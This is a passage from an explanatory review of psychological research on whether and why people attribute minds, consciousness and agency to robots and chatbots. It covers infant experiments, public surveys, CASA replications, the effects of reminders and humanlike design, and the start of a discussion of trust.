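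Their main example comes from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's work among the Azande of Central Africa. When a granary collapsed on some people, the Azande knew that termites had weakened it, but still blamed witchcraft because termites didn't explain why it fell at that moment on those people. Better explanations can also replace ones that appeal to minds. According to Willard and Russell-Wilks, rainmaking rituals in China declined because people adopted a more scientific view of rain, not because anyone showed that the rituals failed.

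This account fits the case of weather better than agent detection does, but it rests mostly on anthropology and existing research, not on a direct test. It may also overstate how much effort is involved. Maij and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge actions to be intentional by default, which would mean that judging an action accidental takes more thought.

Willard and Russell-Wilks build on the three-factor theory that Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in 2007 to explain why people anthropomorphise some things more than others. The first factor is people's knowledge of humans, which makes human thoughts and desires come to mind easily as a model for other things. The second is the wish to understand and influence one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. For example, a farmer who thinks an angry spirit sent a storm can try to appease the spirit.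 The third is the need for company, which can lead lonely people to attribute minds to pets or gadgets.

### What this means for AI

The accounts give different answers when an AI system behaves in ways that its users cannot understand or predict:

| Account | Will users see more of a mind in it? |
|---|---|
| Agency over-detection | Yes, because ambiguous signs set off the detector, especially if the system seems dangerous. |
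| Predictive processing | Only if they already expect a mind. If they expect a machine, they will see a machine. |
| Minds as explanations | Yes, if its behaviour matters to them and they know no simpler cause. Less so once they learn one. |
| Three-factor theory | Yes, especially if they need to predict or control it. Lonely users, and users of more human-like systems, will also see more of a mind. |

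Researchers could separate some of these accounts by telling people that an assistant is an ordinary program and then having it behave oddly on a task that matters to them. If expectations determine whether people see an agent, they should blame a fault in the program. If people infer a mind when they can't otherwise explain something, they should start to wonder what the assistant is trying to do. Both could happen in the same person, since a first impression takes a fraction of a second and an explanation may take days.

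On all of these accounts, unpredictability alone is not enough to make people see an agent. A die is unpredictable, but most people know why and don't need to assume it has intentions. AI is different because even its developers often cannot say why a model gave a particular answer. Someone who knows in general how language models work may still ask why the model gave *that* answer, much as the Azande asked about the granary.

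Reinecke and colleagues compare the present situation to the misty forest because nobody is sure what AI systems are, so people see what they expect. They suggest that this happened to Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient. One of his questions to LaMDA already assumed that it was sentient.

But people in the forest had to judge from a rustle or a shape in the fog whether anything was there at all, while someone using a chatbot gets fluent replies, a much stronger sign of an agent. Even infants respond to conversation. Reinecke and colleagues describe an experiment in which infants of about one year watched an adult talk to a furry box that beeped back. When the box turned, the infants looked in the direction it now faced, as they do with people.

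Willard and Russell-Wilks make a similar point about a 1944 animation by Heider and Simmel, in which adults saw anger and jealousy in moving shapes. Heider and Simmel had designed the shapes to move like agents, so seeing them as agents was hardly an error. Companies likewise design chatbots to converse like people, so even a user with ordinary agent detection would probably respond to one as an agent.

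## Do people put AI with agents, with objects, or somewhere else?

People have different reasons to see a robot vacuum cleaner, a chatbot and a coding assistant as agents. In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) list signs that psychologists think infants may use to identify agents: eyes, an asymmetric body, self-started movement, the pursuit of goals, and contingent behaviour (behaviour that depends on what someone else has just done). The table applies these signs, plus language, to the three kinds of AI.

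| Sign of an agent | Robot | Chatbot | Software agent, such as a coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or body | A body, sometimes a face | Neither, unless the company adds a cartoon or avatar | Neither |
| Moves by itself | Yes | No | No, though a user may see files change |
| Responds to people | Some do, but a vacuum cleaner barely does | Yes, at every turn | Yes, but it may work for long stretches alone |
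| Pursues goals | Within narrow limits | Within a conversation | Yes, and it often tries another way if the first fails |
| Uses language | Some do | Yes | Usually |

A face can be enough for infants to treat an object as an agent. In an experiment described in *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency*, infants aged six and a half months were surprised when a person, or a robot with a human-like face, took an unnecessary detour to a target, but not when a plain block did. Most chatbots have no face, but they do answer people, which may also make them seem like agents.

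### Objects that answer back

Johnson and colleagues tested whether an object can seem like an agent just by responding to people. They sat 83 infants, about 12 months old, opposite either a person or a brown, furry object the size of a dog. For some infants, the object beeped when they made a sound and flashed a light when they moved. For others, it beeped and flashed just as often, but regardless of what they did. The object had eyes, a nose and ears for some infants but not for others. After a minute it turned towards one side of the room, and the researchers counted how many more times the infants looked to that side than to the other.

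The infants followed the object's turn if it had a face or if it had responded to them. Having both made little difference:

| What the infants faced | Extra looks in the direction of the turn |
|---|---|
| A person who responded | 1.62 |
| Object with a face that responded | 1.54 |
| Object without a face that responded | 1.35 |
| Object with a face that did not respond | 1.18 |
| Object with neither | −0.46 (no reliable preference) |

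The object with neither a face nor responses still beeped, flashed and turned by itself. Newborns may prefer to look at things that start moving by themselves, but this movement was not enough to make these one-year-olds look in the direction the object turned.

The response also has to be of the right kind. In *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors*, Tauzin and Gergely (2021) showed ten-month-old infants two unfamiliar objects exchanging short sequences of sounds. Each reply copied the previous sequence in one version, was random in another, and depended partly on the previous sequence in a third. Infants later looked where an object turned only in the third version. A chatbot's replies resemble those in the third version because they depend on the user's message without repeating it.

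In those experiments, the infants either took part in an exchange or overheard one. *Contingency Is Not Enough* (Beier and Carey, 2013) studied overhearing more closely, with 25 infants in each condition of each experiment. The infants watched an experimenter interact with a furry object that always beeped back with the same timing. If the experimenter chatted to the object or playfully clapped hands at it, infants later looked where it turned. If the experimenter knocked two sticks together with a blank expression, they didn't, even when the experimenter stared at the object throughout. Infants who only watch therefore seem to need an exchange that looks social before they follow an object's turns. Earlier experiments suggest that when an object responds to the infants themselves, almost any kind of response is enough, including movements triggered by the infant's kicking.

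Beier and Carey also tested 89 adults, using a green object with no fur, and asked them afterwards why it had turned. After a conversation, 11 of 19 adults used psychological terms, such as "looking" or "wanting". Only 6 of 20 did so when the object had not responded to the experimenter's chat, and 2 of 17 after the sticks. They all surely knew the object was a machine. The experimenter had pretended just as much with the silent object, so playing along with the experimenter may not explain the difference.

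If adults respond to AI in the same way, a chatbot should seem more like an agent than its lack of a body suggests, because it replies directly to the user in what looks like a social exchange. A software agent working through a list of files with nobody talking to it is closer to the object and the sticks. But infants may follow a turning object out of a habit learned from their parents' head movements, without seeing a mind in it. The response also need not be innate, since infants could have learned it by the age of one.

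Chatbots also use words, which the furry object did not. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that people attribute beliefs and intentions to artificial systems most consistently when the systems produce language and respond to what people do. Chatbots seem more conscious when they admit doubt ("I might be wrong"), use an emotional tone or refer to a personal past, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026). In a survey described in *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026), self-reflection and emotion in a chatbot's text influenced how conscious it seemed more than the knowledge it displayed did. But the same feature made the chatbot seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others.

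### Psychology without biology

People may see some signs of an agent in a robot and still not call it one. In *Extraordinary entities*, Weisman (2022) argues that making sense of anything involves two separate but related questions, what kind of thing it is and which causes act on it. People answer the first with a category, such as animal or artifact, and the second by using everyday physics, biology or psychology to explain and predict behaviour. Researchers who study how people see robots have rarely examined the second question.

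It is hard to say whether people put robots with agents or with objects. Nearly everyone except very young children agrees that robots are machines and not alive. Yet people of all ages readily treat them as able to plan, remember and reason. Whether people also see them as social partners is less clear, and seems to depend on age, culture and period.

In Weisman's reading of the research, adults explain what robots do in physical and psychological terms, but not biological ones. They might say that a robot turned left because it wanted to reach the door, but not that it slowed down because it was ill. Children often add social causes, such as friendship, and only the youngest add biological ones.

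This combination is unusual, because in humans and animals the body limits the mind. People see badly in the dark, think worse after a sleepless night and rarely adopt goals that would kill them. Weisman suggests asking whether people expect a robot to work less well at night, or think that it could not adopt a self-destructive goal. If they do, they are assuming that the machine has biological limits, which it may not have. Someone could make this mistake about an AI system even while correctly believing that it is not alive.

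The second question is also more urgent in practice. When an AI assistant starts deleting files, the developer first needs to know what it will do next.

### Are robots a new category?

Kahn and Shen proposed in 2017 that social robots may become a "new ontological category", a basic kind of thing alongside animals and artifacts. Adults may keep treating robots as exceptions to the division between animals and artifacts, but on this view children who grow up with robots will find a third category normal.

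*A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations*, a review of why people treat robots as animate, describes a study by Kahn and others in which a child said of the robot Robovie, "he's half living, half not". Participants in research by Sherry Turkle and colleagues called robots "kind of alive" or "alive enough". Children who played with the robot dog AIBO attributed mental states to it and called it "he", although most considered it inanimate. Some children who believed that the humanoid robot Cog was alive said it failed to move because it was tired, which is both a biological and a psychological explanation.

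Weisman replies that people have always lived with things that are hard to place. Plants are alive but don't walk around, and young children find them difficult to classify. Viruses reproduce and evolve but do nothing on their own. Ghosts have intentions but are by definition dead. Weisman concludes that the boundary between animate beings and objects was never sharp, and that if this rough division has coexisted with all of these, robots need not overturn it.

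Weisman grants that robots may be hard to classify for a new reason. People seem to regard them as animate in some senses and inanimate in others, whereas plants, germs and spirits may fit neither description. A new category could also form gradually, as people notice that several things have minds of a sort but no biology and begin to group them together. The grouping may then affect what people expect of the next such thing they encounter.

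Children who call a robot "half living" may be combining the only two words they have for it, without having a third concept. Stronger evidence would be that children generalise within the supposed category, for example by expecting something new they learn about one robot to be true of a chatbot but not of a dog or a toaster. Kahn and Shen's prediction also concerns a change between generations, so testing it requires asking children the same questions over many years.

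Findings about robots may not apply to chatbots. Children could touch Robovie and AIBO and see them move. A chatbot on a tablet communicates by voice or text, and in some ways it is more like Weisman's spirits, which have a psychology and a social life but no body. Some adults seem to think of AI similarly, since people in recent surveys have compared it to genies as well as tools.

### How much mind people attribute to AI

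*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison. In it, 975 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity, rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a plate, a river, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, each shown with a picture and a two-sentence description.

The researchers measured agency by asking how far each thing can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. They measured experience by asking how far it can feel pain and pleasure. Participants answered each question on a scale from 0 to 100.

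The AI systems' average agency ratings ranged from 22, for a robot puppy called Jennie, to 39, for Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. A rock scored 4 and an adult human 94. All the AI systems scored above the inanimate objects and below an ant. Their experience ratings were much lower, from 5 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for Jennie. Participants rated ChatGPT and a rock about equally capable of feeling pain and pleasure.

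Jennie ranked lowest of the AI systems for agency and highest for experience, so a single scale from object to person would not capture how people see it. This fits the two dimensions that Gray, Gray and Wegner found in 2007. It also suggests that lifelike looks and a purpose such as companionship can make people think an AI system can feel more without making them think it can plan more.

Participants' moral judgments followed yet another pattern. Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be for each thing to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. On these questions, ChatGPT scored about as high as a cat, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving car about as high as a chimpanzee. Cicero, which rated highest for agency among the AI systems, scored fairly low. Participants may have been thinking about how much damage a car can do rather than how well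 it plans.

The comparisons with animals are easy to over-interpret. Participants rated toddlers below ants for agency, presumably because toddlers have little self-control, but this doesn't mean that people see toddlers as less than insects. Cicero's score was not reliably different from a toddler's. The descriptions may also have influenced the ratings. Participants read that Cicero can "negotiate, cooperate, and use deceptive strategies", which describes an agent, and few of them can have had any experience with Cicero.

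In earlier studies, people put robots elsewhere on the ladder. Participants in a study by Gray and colleagues placed the agency of the robot Kismet between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child. In a later study cited by Ladak and colleagues, people thought that eight AI systems, including Alexa and a humanoid robot, had less agency than a frog. The two studies used different systems, questions and points of comparison. The finding that people attribute more agency than experience to AI has held up much better than any exact position on the ladder.

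### Why surveys disagree

Surveys about consciousness seem to contradict each other even more. In 2024 Colombatto and Fleming reported that most Americans attribute some consciousness to ChatGPT. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) gives the figure as 67 per cent of 300 people. But in a nationally representative 2023 survey cited by Ladak and colleagues, only 10 per cent said ChatGPT was sentient, meaning able to have positive and negative experiences.

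In May 2024, for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience. They defined this as having a point of view of one's own, which covers both perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among the researchers. The averages were much higher, at 16 and 12 per cent, because a minority in each group gave high estimates. An article about the survey could therefore give very different impressions of public opinion depending on whether it reported the median or the average.

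Much of the disagreement disappears once the wording is taken into account. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes Colombatto and Fleming's result more exactly: a majority were willing to attribute "some possibility" of consciousness to language models. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that ChatGPT has any experiences at all. That person could give the typical answer in every one of these surveys, whose questions appear here in simplified form:

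| Question | What the survey found | This person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is ChatGPT sentient? | 10 per cent said yes | No |
| Is there some possibility that ChatGPT is conscious? | 67 per cent allowed it | Yes |
| How likely is it that AI systems have subjective experience now? | Median of 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| How far can ChatGPT feel pain and pleasure, from 0 to 100? | About as far as a rock | Close to 0 |

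Headlines present people's belief that AI might be conscious as a belief that it is. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*, which announced Colombatto and Fleming's study, includes "most people say yes" in its title. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* also omits the uncertainty, although the article notes that non-experts do not understand consciousness the way a neuroscientist would.

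The answer options also affect survey results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI. When people can choose a middle answer, many do, and fewer report a positive view. In a recent Pew survey, 37 per cent chose the middle option and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. When a survey asks whether ChatGPT is conscious, a "not sure" option probably has a similar effect, because people can choose it instead of yes or no.

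Two people who choose the same answer may mean different things. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that nobody had systematically investigated the different mental states behind claims that chatbots are conscious. One user who makes this claim may firmly believe it, while another may be reporting a passing impression or speaking playfully. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming also report in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025) that people's judgments of a language model's experience are distinct from their judgments of its intelligence. A survey that asks only whether AI has "a mind" therefore combines two opinions.

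The word "AI" brings different things to mind at different times. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 29 per cent thought first of chatbots and only 8 per cent of robots or science fiction. People who answered questions about "AI" before ChatGPT existed probably had something else in mind. *AI and Consciousness* describes the public as increasingly ready to see current technology as conscious, but comparing surveys with different questions cannot establish a trend. Researchers would have to ask the same question repeatedly, preferably about a named product.

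One reason to expect an increase is that most of the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. The AI researchers were less convinced. For each task in the survey, no more than half of them thought experience was necessary. If the public keeps its belief while AI takes on more of this work, people may conclude that AI has experiences. They could instead drop the belief, as people who once thought chess required a mind may have done when computers learned to play it.

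### Machine, tool or companion

Experiments can show how easily people change where they place AI, which a one-time survey can't. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos corresponded to Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text (the physical stance), another as tools for particular tasks (the design stance), and the third as possible companions with intentions (the intentional stance). Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

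The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other three groups. The change was largest for thinking and feeling, and absent for bodily states:

| Type of capacity | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning or remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that also includes having intentions and free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

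In every group, people attributed far more cognitive capacities to the models than emotional ones, and hardly any physiological ones. Weisman found the same pattern, psychology without biology, in how people see robots.

Five of the 40 capacities came up in the companion video, but the effect remained when the researchers left those five out, so participants were not simply repeating what they had heard. They may still have guessed what the researchers wanted. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a second experiment with 604 people nine months later, in August 2025, which makes a chance result unlikely.

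Participants who watched the other two videos, on how a language model works or what it is useful for, attributed about as much mind to it as those who saw no video. The simplest explanation is that most people already think of language models as something close to machines or tools, and that a mention of companionship changes this view slightly. Even after the companion video, the average emotional rating was close to the bottom of the scale. Participants attributed more mind to the models after the companion video than after the tool video, but they trusted the models' answers less.

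Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, found that 27 per cent of US adults who use the internet turn to AI for emotional or social purposes, including two-thirds of daily chatbot users. These people may see more of a mind in AI than others do. Colombatto and Fleming found that frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it, but people who already see a mind in a chatbot may also choose to talk to it more. An experiment that Ladak and colleagues cite suggests that use itself has some effect, because people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading its answers to three short prompts.

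## Does knowing that AI is a machine switch the reaction off?

People can say that a chatbot is a machine and still treat it as a person. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), a 35-year-old man admitted to "automatically treating ChatGPT as a person" although he knew it was AI, and a 25-year-old woman called it "something in-between" a tool and a human. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, about 66 per cent of participants stressed that chatbots lack emotions, consciousness or autonomy. Yet the same group reported, on average, a moderate to high liking for casual chat with them.

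If people sort things into agents and objects automatically, they should often react to an AI as an agent even when they know it is a machine. But people can also be friendly to a machine out of habit, without seeing it as an agent.

### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues ran experiments on how people treat computers. They concluded that people apply the same social rules to computers as to each other, a theory they called "computers are social actors". According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favoured a computer on their own team, even while denying that computers deserved social treatment.

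Reeves and Nass thought people react this way because human brains evolved when only living things showed rich social behaviour, and have had no time to adapt to computers. *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) summarises a later explanation by Nass and Moon, which relies on learning. In their account, people practise social rules so often that they follow them like a script. Once something starts the script, they stop checking whether the rule still makes sense.

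A 1994 experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to give kinder feedback about someone's work to that person's face than to a third party. The researchers had a computer teach students facts about American culture, quiz them and praise its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and ten others did so on an identical machine in another room. The computer had no voice or face and referred to itself as "this computer" rather than "I". Even so, students who answered on the computer that had taught them gave it clearly better ratings.

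Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university and found no difference (d = −0.03):

| Average score | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 1994 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Replication, 2022 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to computers only while the technology is new. The students of the early 1990s used computers mainly for email and word processing, and had little experience with computers that behaved socially. In later experiments, people responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. In another study, people chatted with a chatbot "friend" over three weeks and rated it less likeable each time. If Heyselaar is right, people may stop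 responding socially to today's chatbots within a generation.

But novelty does not explain all of these results well. Few people were probably used to chatbots in 2003, or to robots in 2021. The original experiment may have overestimated the effect, since it compared only 20 people. Heyselaar also concedes that the Dutch participants may have assumed the two computers shared data, and so been polite on both. That would explain why their scores on both computers were close to those of the polite group in 1994.

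Other researchers think that familiarity changes social reactions rather than ending them. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised theory in which frequent users develop separate scripts for dealing with machines. They might then thank a chatbot automatically, out of a habit formed by using machines rather than by talking to people.

Current chatbots also give much stronger social cues than a desktop computer did in 1994. For this reason, and because the technology is still new, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects the theory to hold for language models despite the failed replication. So far, there is little sign that experienced users find chatbots less humanlike. In *CompanionSim* (2026), frequent AI users rated chatbots as slightly more humanlike than other participants did. *Humanlike AI Design Increases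 Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), a ten-country study, found no relationship between previous use and how humanlike people found chatbots. Neither result rules out that the reaction fades with experience, because people who stop finding chatbots humanlike may also stop using them. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same users for years.

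### What people say and what they do

Researchers can measure mind perception explicitly, by asking people whether a machine has a mind, or implicitly, by inferring it from how people behave. One implicit measure adapts the Sally-Anne test, in which a character puts an object away and someone moves it while the character is out of the room. People who predict that a robot in the character's position will look where it left the object are treating the robot as having a false belief.

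*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) summarises research in which implicit and explicit measures agree only in part. For robots, most implicit measures, including the Sally-Anne test, give different results from asking people directly. The exception is a 2024 study by Koban and Banks, in which people's implicit impressions of a robot's feelings matched what they said about its mind. Other research links treating machines socially to implicit but not explicit humanisation. The two kinds of measure do agree on a cruder comparison. In a study described in *From robots to chatbots*, both showed that people attribute more agency and experience to humans than to robots.

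An automatic reaction would produce this kind of disagreement, but so would Dennett's intentional stance. People can predict that the robot will look in the old place just by working out what a rational system would do with outdated information. Dennett's chess player predicts a computer's moves in the same way, and can sincerely deny that the computer has a mind. The Sally-Anne test may therefore show how people predict a robot's behaviour rather than what they secretly believe about it.

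Banks and Li's own experiment measured mind perception only with explicit ratings, so it cannot settle this. It does test whether people need to see a mind in a chatbot to find it companionable. If they were only following social scripts, describing the chatbot as having a mind should not affect how companionable they find it.

Banks and Li recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, and introduced them to Jackie, a character on the companion app Replika. Half read that Jackie computes its answers and simulates warmth "without any mind or emotion". The other half read that Jackie reflects and has a deep mind and emotions. After chatting for 15 minutes, people told that Jackie has a mind saw slightly more potential for bonding with it (p = 0.04). They were no more likely to think that Jackie could inspire or improve them, and both groups were sceptical overall.

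This is weak evidence that scripts are not the whole explanation. However, the groups' written impressions of Jackie just after reading the descriptions did not differ detectably, so it is unclear what the descriptions changed. Talking to Jackie did not persuade people that it could feel. They rated AI's capacity for experience at 2.3 out of 7 beforehand and gave Jackie the same rating afterwards.

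Polite or apologetic behaviour is weak evidence that someone sees a mind. People may write "please" out of habit, because they think it gets better answers, or because they don't want to get used to being rude. "Sorry, I meant the other folder" may just be a quick way to correct an instruction. Freire and colleagues describe another possibility, "sociomorphing", in which people respond to social abilities that a machine really has without thinking of those abilities as human. For example, a chatbot takes turns in conversation, and the user has to take turns with it.

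Behaviour that leaves people worse off would be stronger evidence. If developers held back criticism of a faulty program to spare an assistant's feelings, and got worse code as a result, habit would be a less convincing explanation.

### The Embodied Hijack

Sheila Macrine's *The Embodied Hijack*, published in August 2026, tries to explain why people can feel reassured when a chatbot "listens", even when they know that nobody is listening. It covers deeper reactions like this one rather than habits such as saying "please".

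Macrine starts from the fact that, until recently, anything that could hold a fluent conversation was a living body that had to keep itself alive, could be hurt and persisted over time. Masks, puppets and recorded voices are only partial exceptions because each depends on a living person. Fluent, responsive talk was therefore such a reliable sign of a living speaker that human brains did not need a separate check for one. Language models can now talk this way without a living body.

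In Macrine's account, which builds on predictive processing, people expect a living speaker so strongly that a fluent reply is enough to make them sense one. Learning that language models have no body does not change the expectations that guide their perception from moment to moment. Macrine sees this reaction as the brain working normally in a world that has changed.

The hypothesis predicts that people's reactions depend on how closely a system imitates a living speaker, whatever they believe about it. Macrine proposes an experiment to test this but does not carry it out. Two groups would use the same language model, one through text alone and the other through a version that also has a voice and refers to itself as "I". The researchers would tell everyone that the model has no inner life and ask them to confirm that they understood. Both groups should then give similar answers about whether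 it has a mind, but the group with the voice should confide in it more, excuse its errors more readily and rely on its advice differently. It would count against the hypothesis if people's behaviour followed their beliefs instead, or if the groups behaved alike.

Macrine cites several findings as support, including a survey in which many people attributed consciousness to ChatGPT. But surveys measure people's stated beliefs, and the hypothesis is about reactions that go beyond those beliefs. Macrine also cites an experiment with 2,165 people in which a synthetic voice made a language model seem more human and its information more accurate. This shows that voice affects people's judgments, but it doesn't rule out an effect of belief.

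Some evidence suggests that believing a chatbot is human affects the reaction. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that people shared more about themselves, and felt more supported, when researchers led them to believe that a chatbot was human. Macrine uses willingness to disclose as one measure of the automatic reaction. The result is still consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which fluent talk always produces some reaction and belief strengthens or weakens it.

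The evolutionary part of the argument needs separate evidence. Most of today's adults grew up when only people could hold a conversation, so they could have learned to expect a living speaker without inheriting that expectation. The expectation should be weaker in children who grow up with chatbots if it is learned, but if it is innate, those children should react much as their parents do.

### Reminders

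Reminding people that a chatbot is a machine may affect what they believe, but the chatbot remains just as fluent. Macrine therefore expects reminders to have limited and short-lived effects.

In their first study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat for about four minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told participants that it was a chatbot, and instructed it not to pretend to be human or claim human characteristics. Afterwards, 68 per cent rated it "somewhat" or "completely" humanlike, and 75 per cent rated it towards the "conscious" end of a five-point scale. Telling people that it was a chatbot did not prevent these ratings. It may have reduced them, but the study could not show this because everyone received the same information.

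The consciousness ratings may not reflect firm beliefs. When participants explained in their own words why the chatbot had seemed human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness.

In *CompanionSim*, disclaimers in which a chatbot described itself as an AI made American participants like it less and trust its abilities less. The disclaimers did not lower participants' ratings of how humanlike it was.

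Reminders could also do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper in which Laestadius and Campos-Castillo criticise policies that require regular reminders. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they already know their companions aren't human. Some confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens the attachment. Reminding an isolated person that their only source of support isn't human might make them feel even more alone.

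The claim about confiding seems to conflict with the experiment Dolan describes, in which people disclosed more to a supposed human. Both could be right, since people who choose an AI companion may differ from people who talk to a chatbot for a study. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for more research on when to send or pause reminders. The evidence that knowing an AI is a machine doesn't prevent attachment is stronger than the evidence that reminders cause distress.

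Standard warnings don't address whether a chatbot has a mind. Researchers writing on the Oxford Uehiro blog doubt that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect users from the risks of anthropomorphism. People make mistakes too, so a user could take this warning seriously and still see the chatbot as a person.

### Less human wording

Critics often object when AI companies and journalists say that AI "thinks" or "decides". *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such words make people trust a product more. The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two tutoring apps, and asked 954 people to choose between the products in each pair. They described one product in human terms and the other without them, and varied which product got which wording.

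When participants chose which product they would trust for themselves, they picked the one with the more human description 51 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from half (p = 0.14). They did favour the more human description for recommendation systems and personal assistants, and the plainer one for drones in one of the two studies. A few such differences would arise by chance in so many comparisons, but the one for personal assistants appeared in both studies. Some participants said they distrusted both products and chose the one that could do less damage, so the products' functions may have mattered more than their descriptions.

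*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts. Participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. One version of the language model text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants gave their views on five topics, including who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether humans could lose control of it.

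The wording had little or no immediate effect on these views. A separate group's views did change after they read articles about the dangers of AI, so the experiment could detect a shift. The analysis included responses from 815 people in total.

These results are evidence against the idea that a few careful word choices will change public opinion. They are weaker evidence about mind perception, because neither experiment asked people how much of a mind they saw in the system. Many participants had also probably spent years reading about AI that "thinks", and a single session may be too short to undo this. A short video did lead people to attribute more mind to language models in the experiments by Chen, Kim and colleagues, but it presented the models as possible companions, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only the wording.

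### Less human design

Changing the chatbot itself has a clearer effect. In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told 2,400 people in six countries that they were talking to a language model, and randomly gave each person one of four versions. The least human one had a robot emoji, replied at a steady speed and kept to the facts. The most human one had a person emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote informally, varied its response times, expressed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. Of the other two, one combined human presentation with factual conversation, and the other combined robotic presentation with friendly conversation.

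| Version | Increase in "humanlike" rating, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Human presentation only | 0.20 |
| Friendly conversation only | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.39 |

The increases are relative to the least human version. The design made no significant difference to how conscious, intelligent or competent the chatbot seemed. This loosely fits Macrine's prediction, because people responded to the signals without judging the chatbot to be more conscious. But a chatbot that writes more like a person is more humanlike in that respect, so people who notice this are not mistaken.

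The effect was also modest. The full redesign significantly raised the rating in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. In the first study, people in six countries, including Indonesia and Nigeria, rated the same chatbot 0.69 points more humanlike on average than people in four others, including the United States and Japan. This gap between the two groups of countries was larger than the effect of all the design changes combined.

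Part of the reason may be that even the plainest version holds a conversation. When people in the first study explained their impressions, 32 per cent mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24 per cent how well the chatbot understood their perspective, and 22 per cent how fast it replied. A company can't change these qualities as easily as it can replace an emoji, because few users would want a chatbot that understands them less well.

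*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in more than 2,000 interactions. People anthropomorphised a model more if it seemed warm and seemed to understand what they were thinking, but not if it seemed more competent. Companies might therefore be able to make a model seem less human without making it less capable, for example by training it to use a less human-like tone. But warmth and apparent understanding also made the model seem more useful.

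However, friendliness does not always make a chatbot seem more human. Women in *CompanionSim* rated chatbots that behaved like companions as less humanlike and less likeable than other chatbots, while men's ratings did not differ significantly between the two.

Macrine's most radical suggestion is to remove the conversation. A code-completion tool can use the same language model as a chatbot but only insert code where a programmer is typing, with no greeting, persona or apology. Removing the conversation would probably weaken the reaction far more than a robot emoji does, but it would not help people who need to ask the system a question.

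## Does seeing a mind in an AI make people trust it more?

People can mean different things by trusting an AI system. A developer who trusts a coding assistant may expect it to delete the right folder. This is performance trust, the expectation that a system will do its job accurately and reliably. The developer may also expect the assistant to be honest about its mistakes and to care whether the files survive. This is relationship trust, the expectation that the system means well.

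Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, uses a similar distinction to criticise official documents for calling AI "trustworthy", because the word suggests honesty and goodwill as well as reliability. A car can disappoint its owner by breaking down, but only someone capable of goodwill can betray them. Some philosophers conclude that it makes no sense to trust AI, though most people seem to disagree. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

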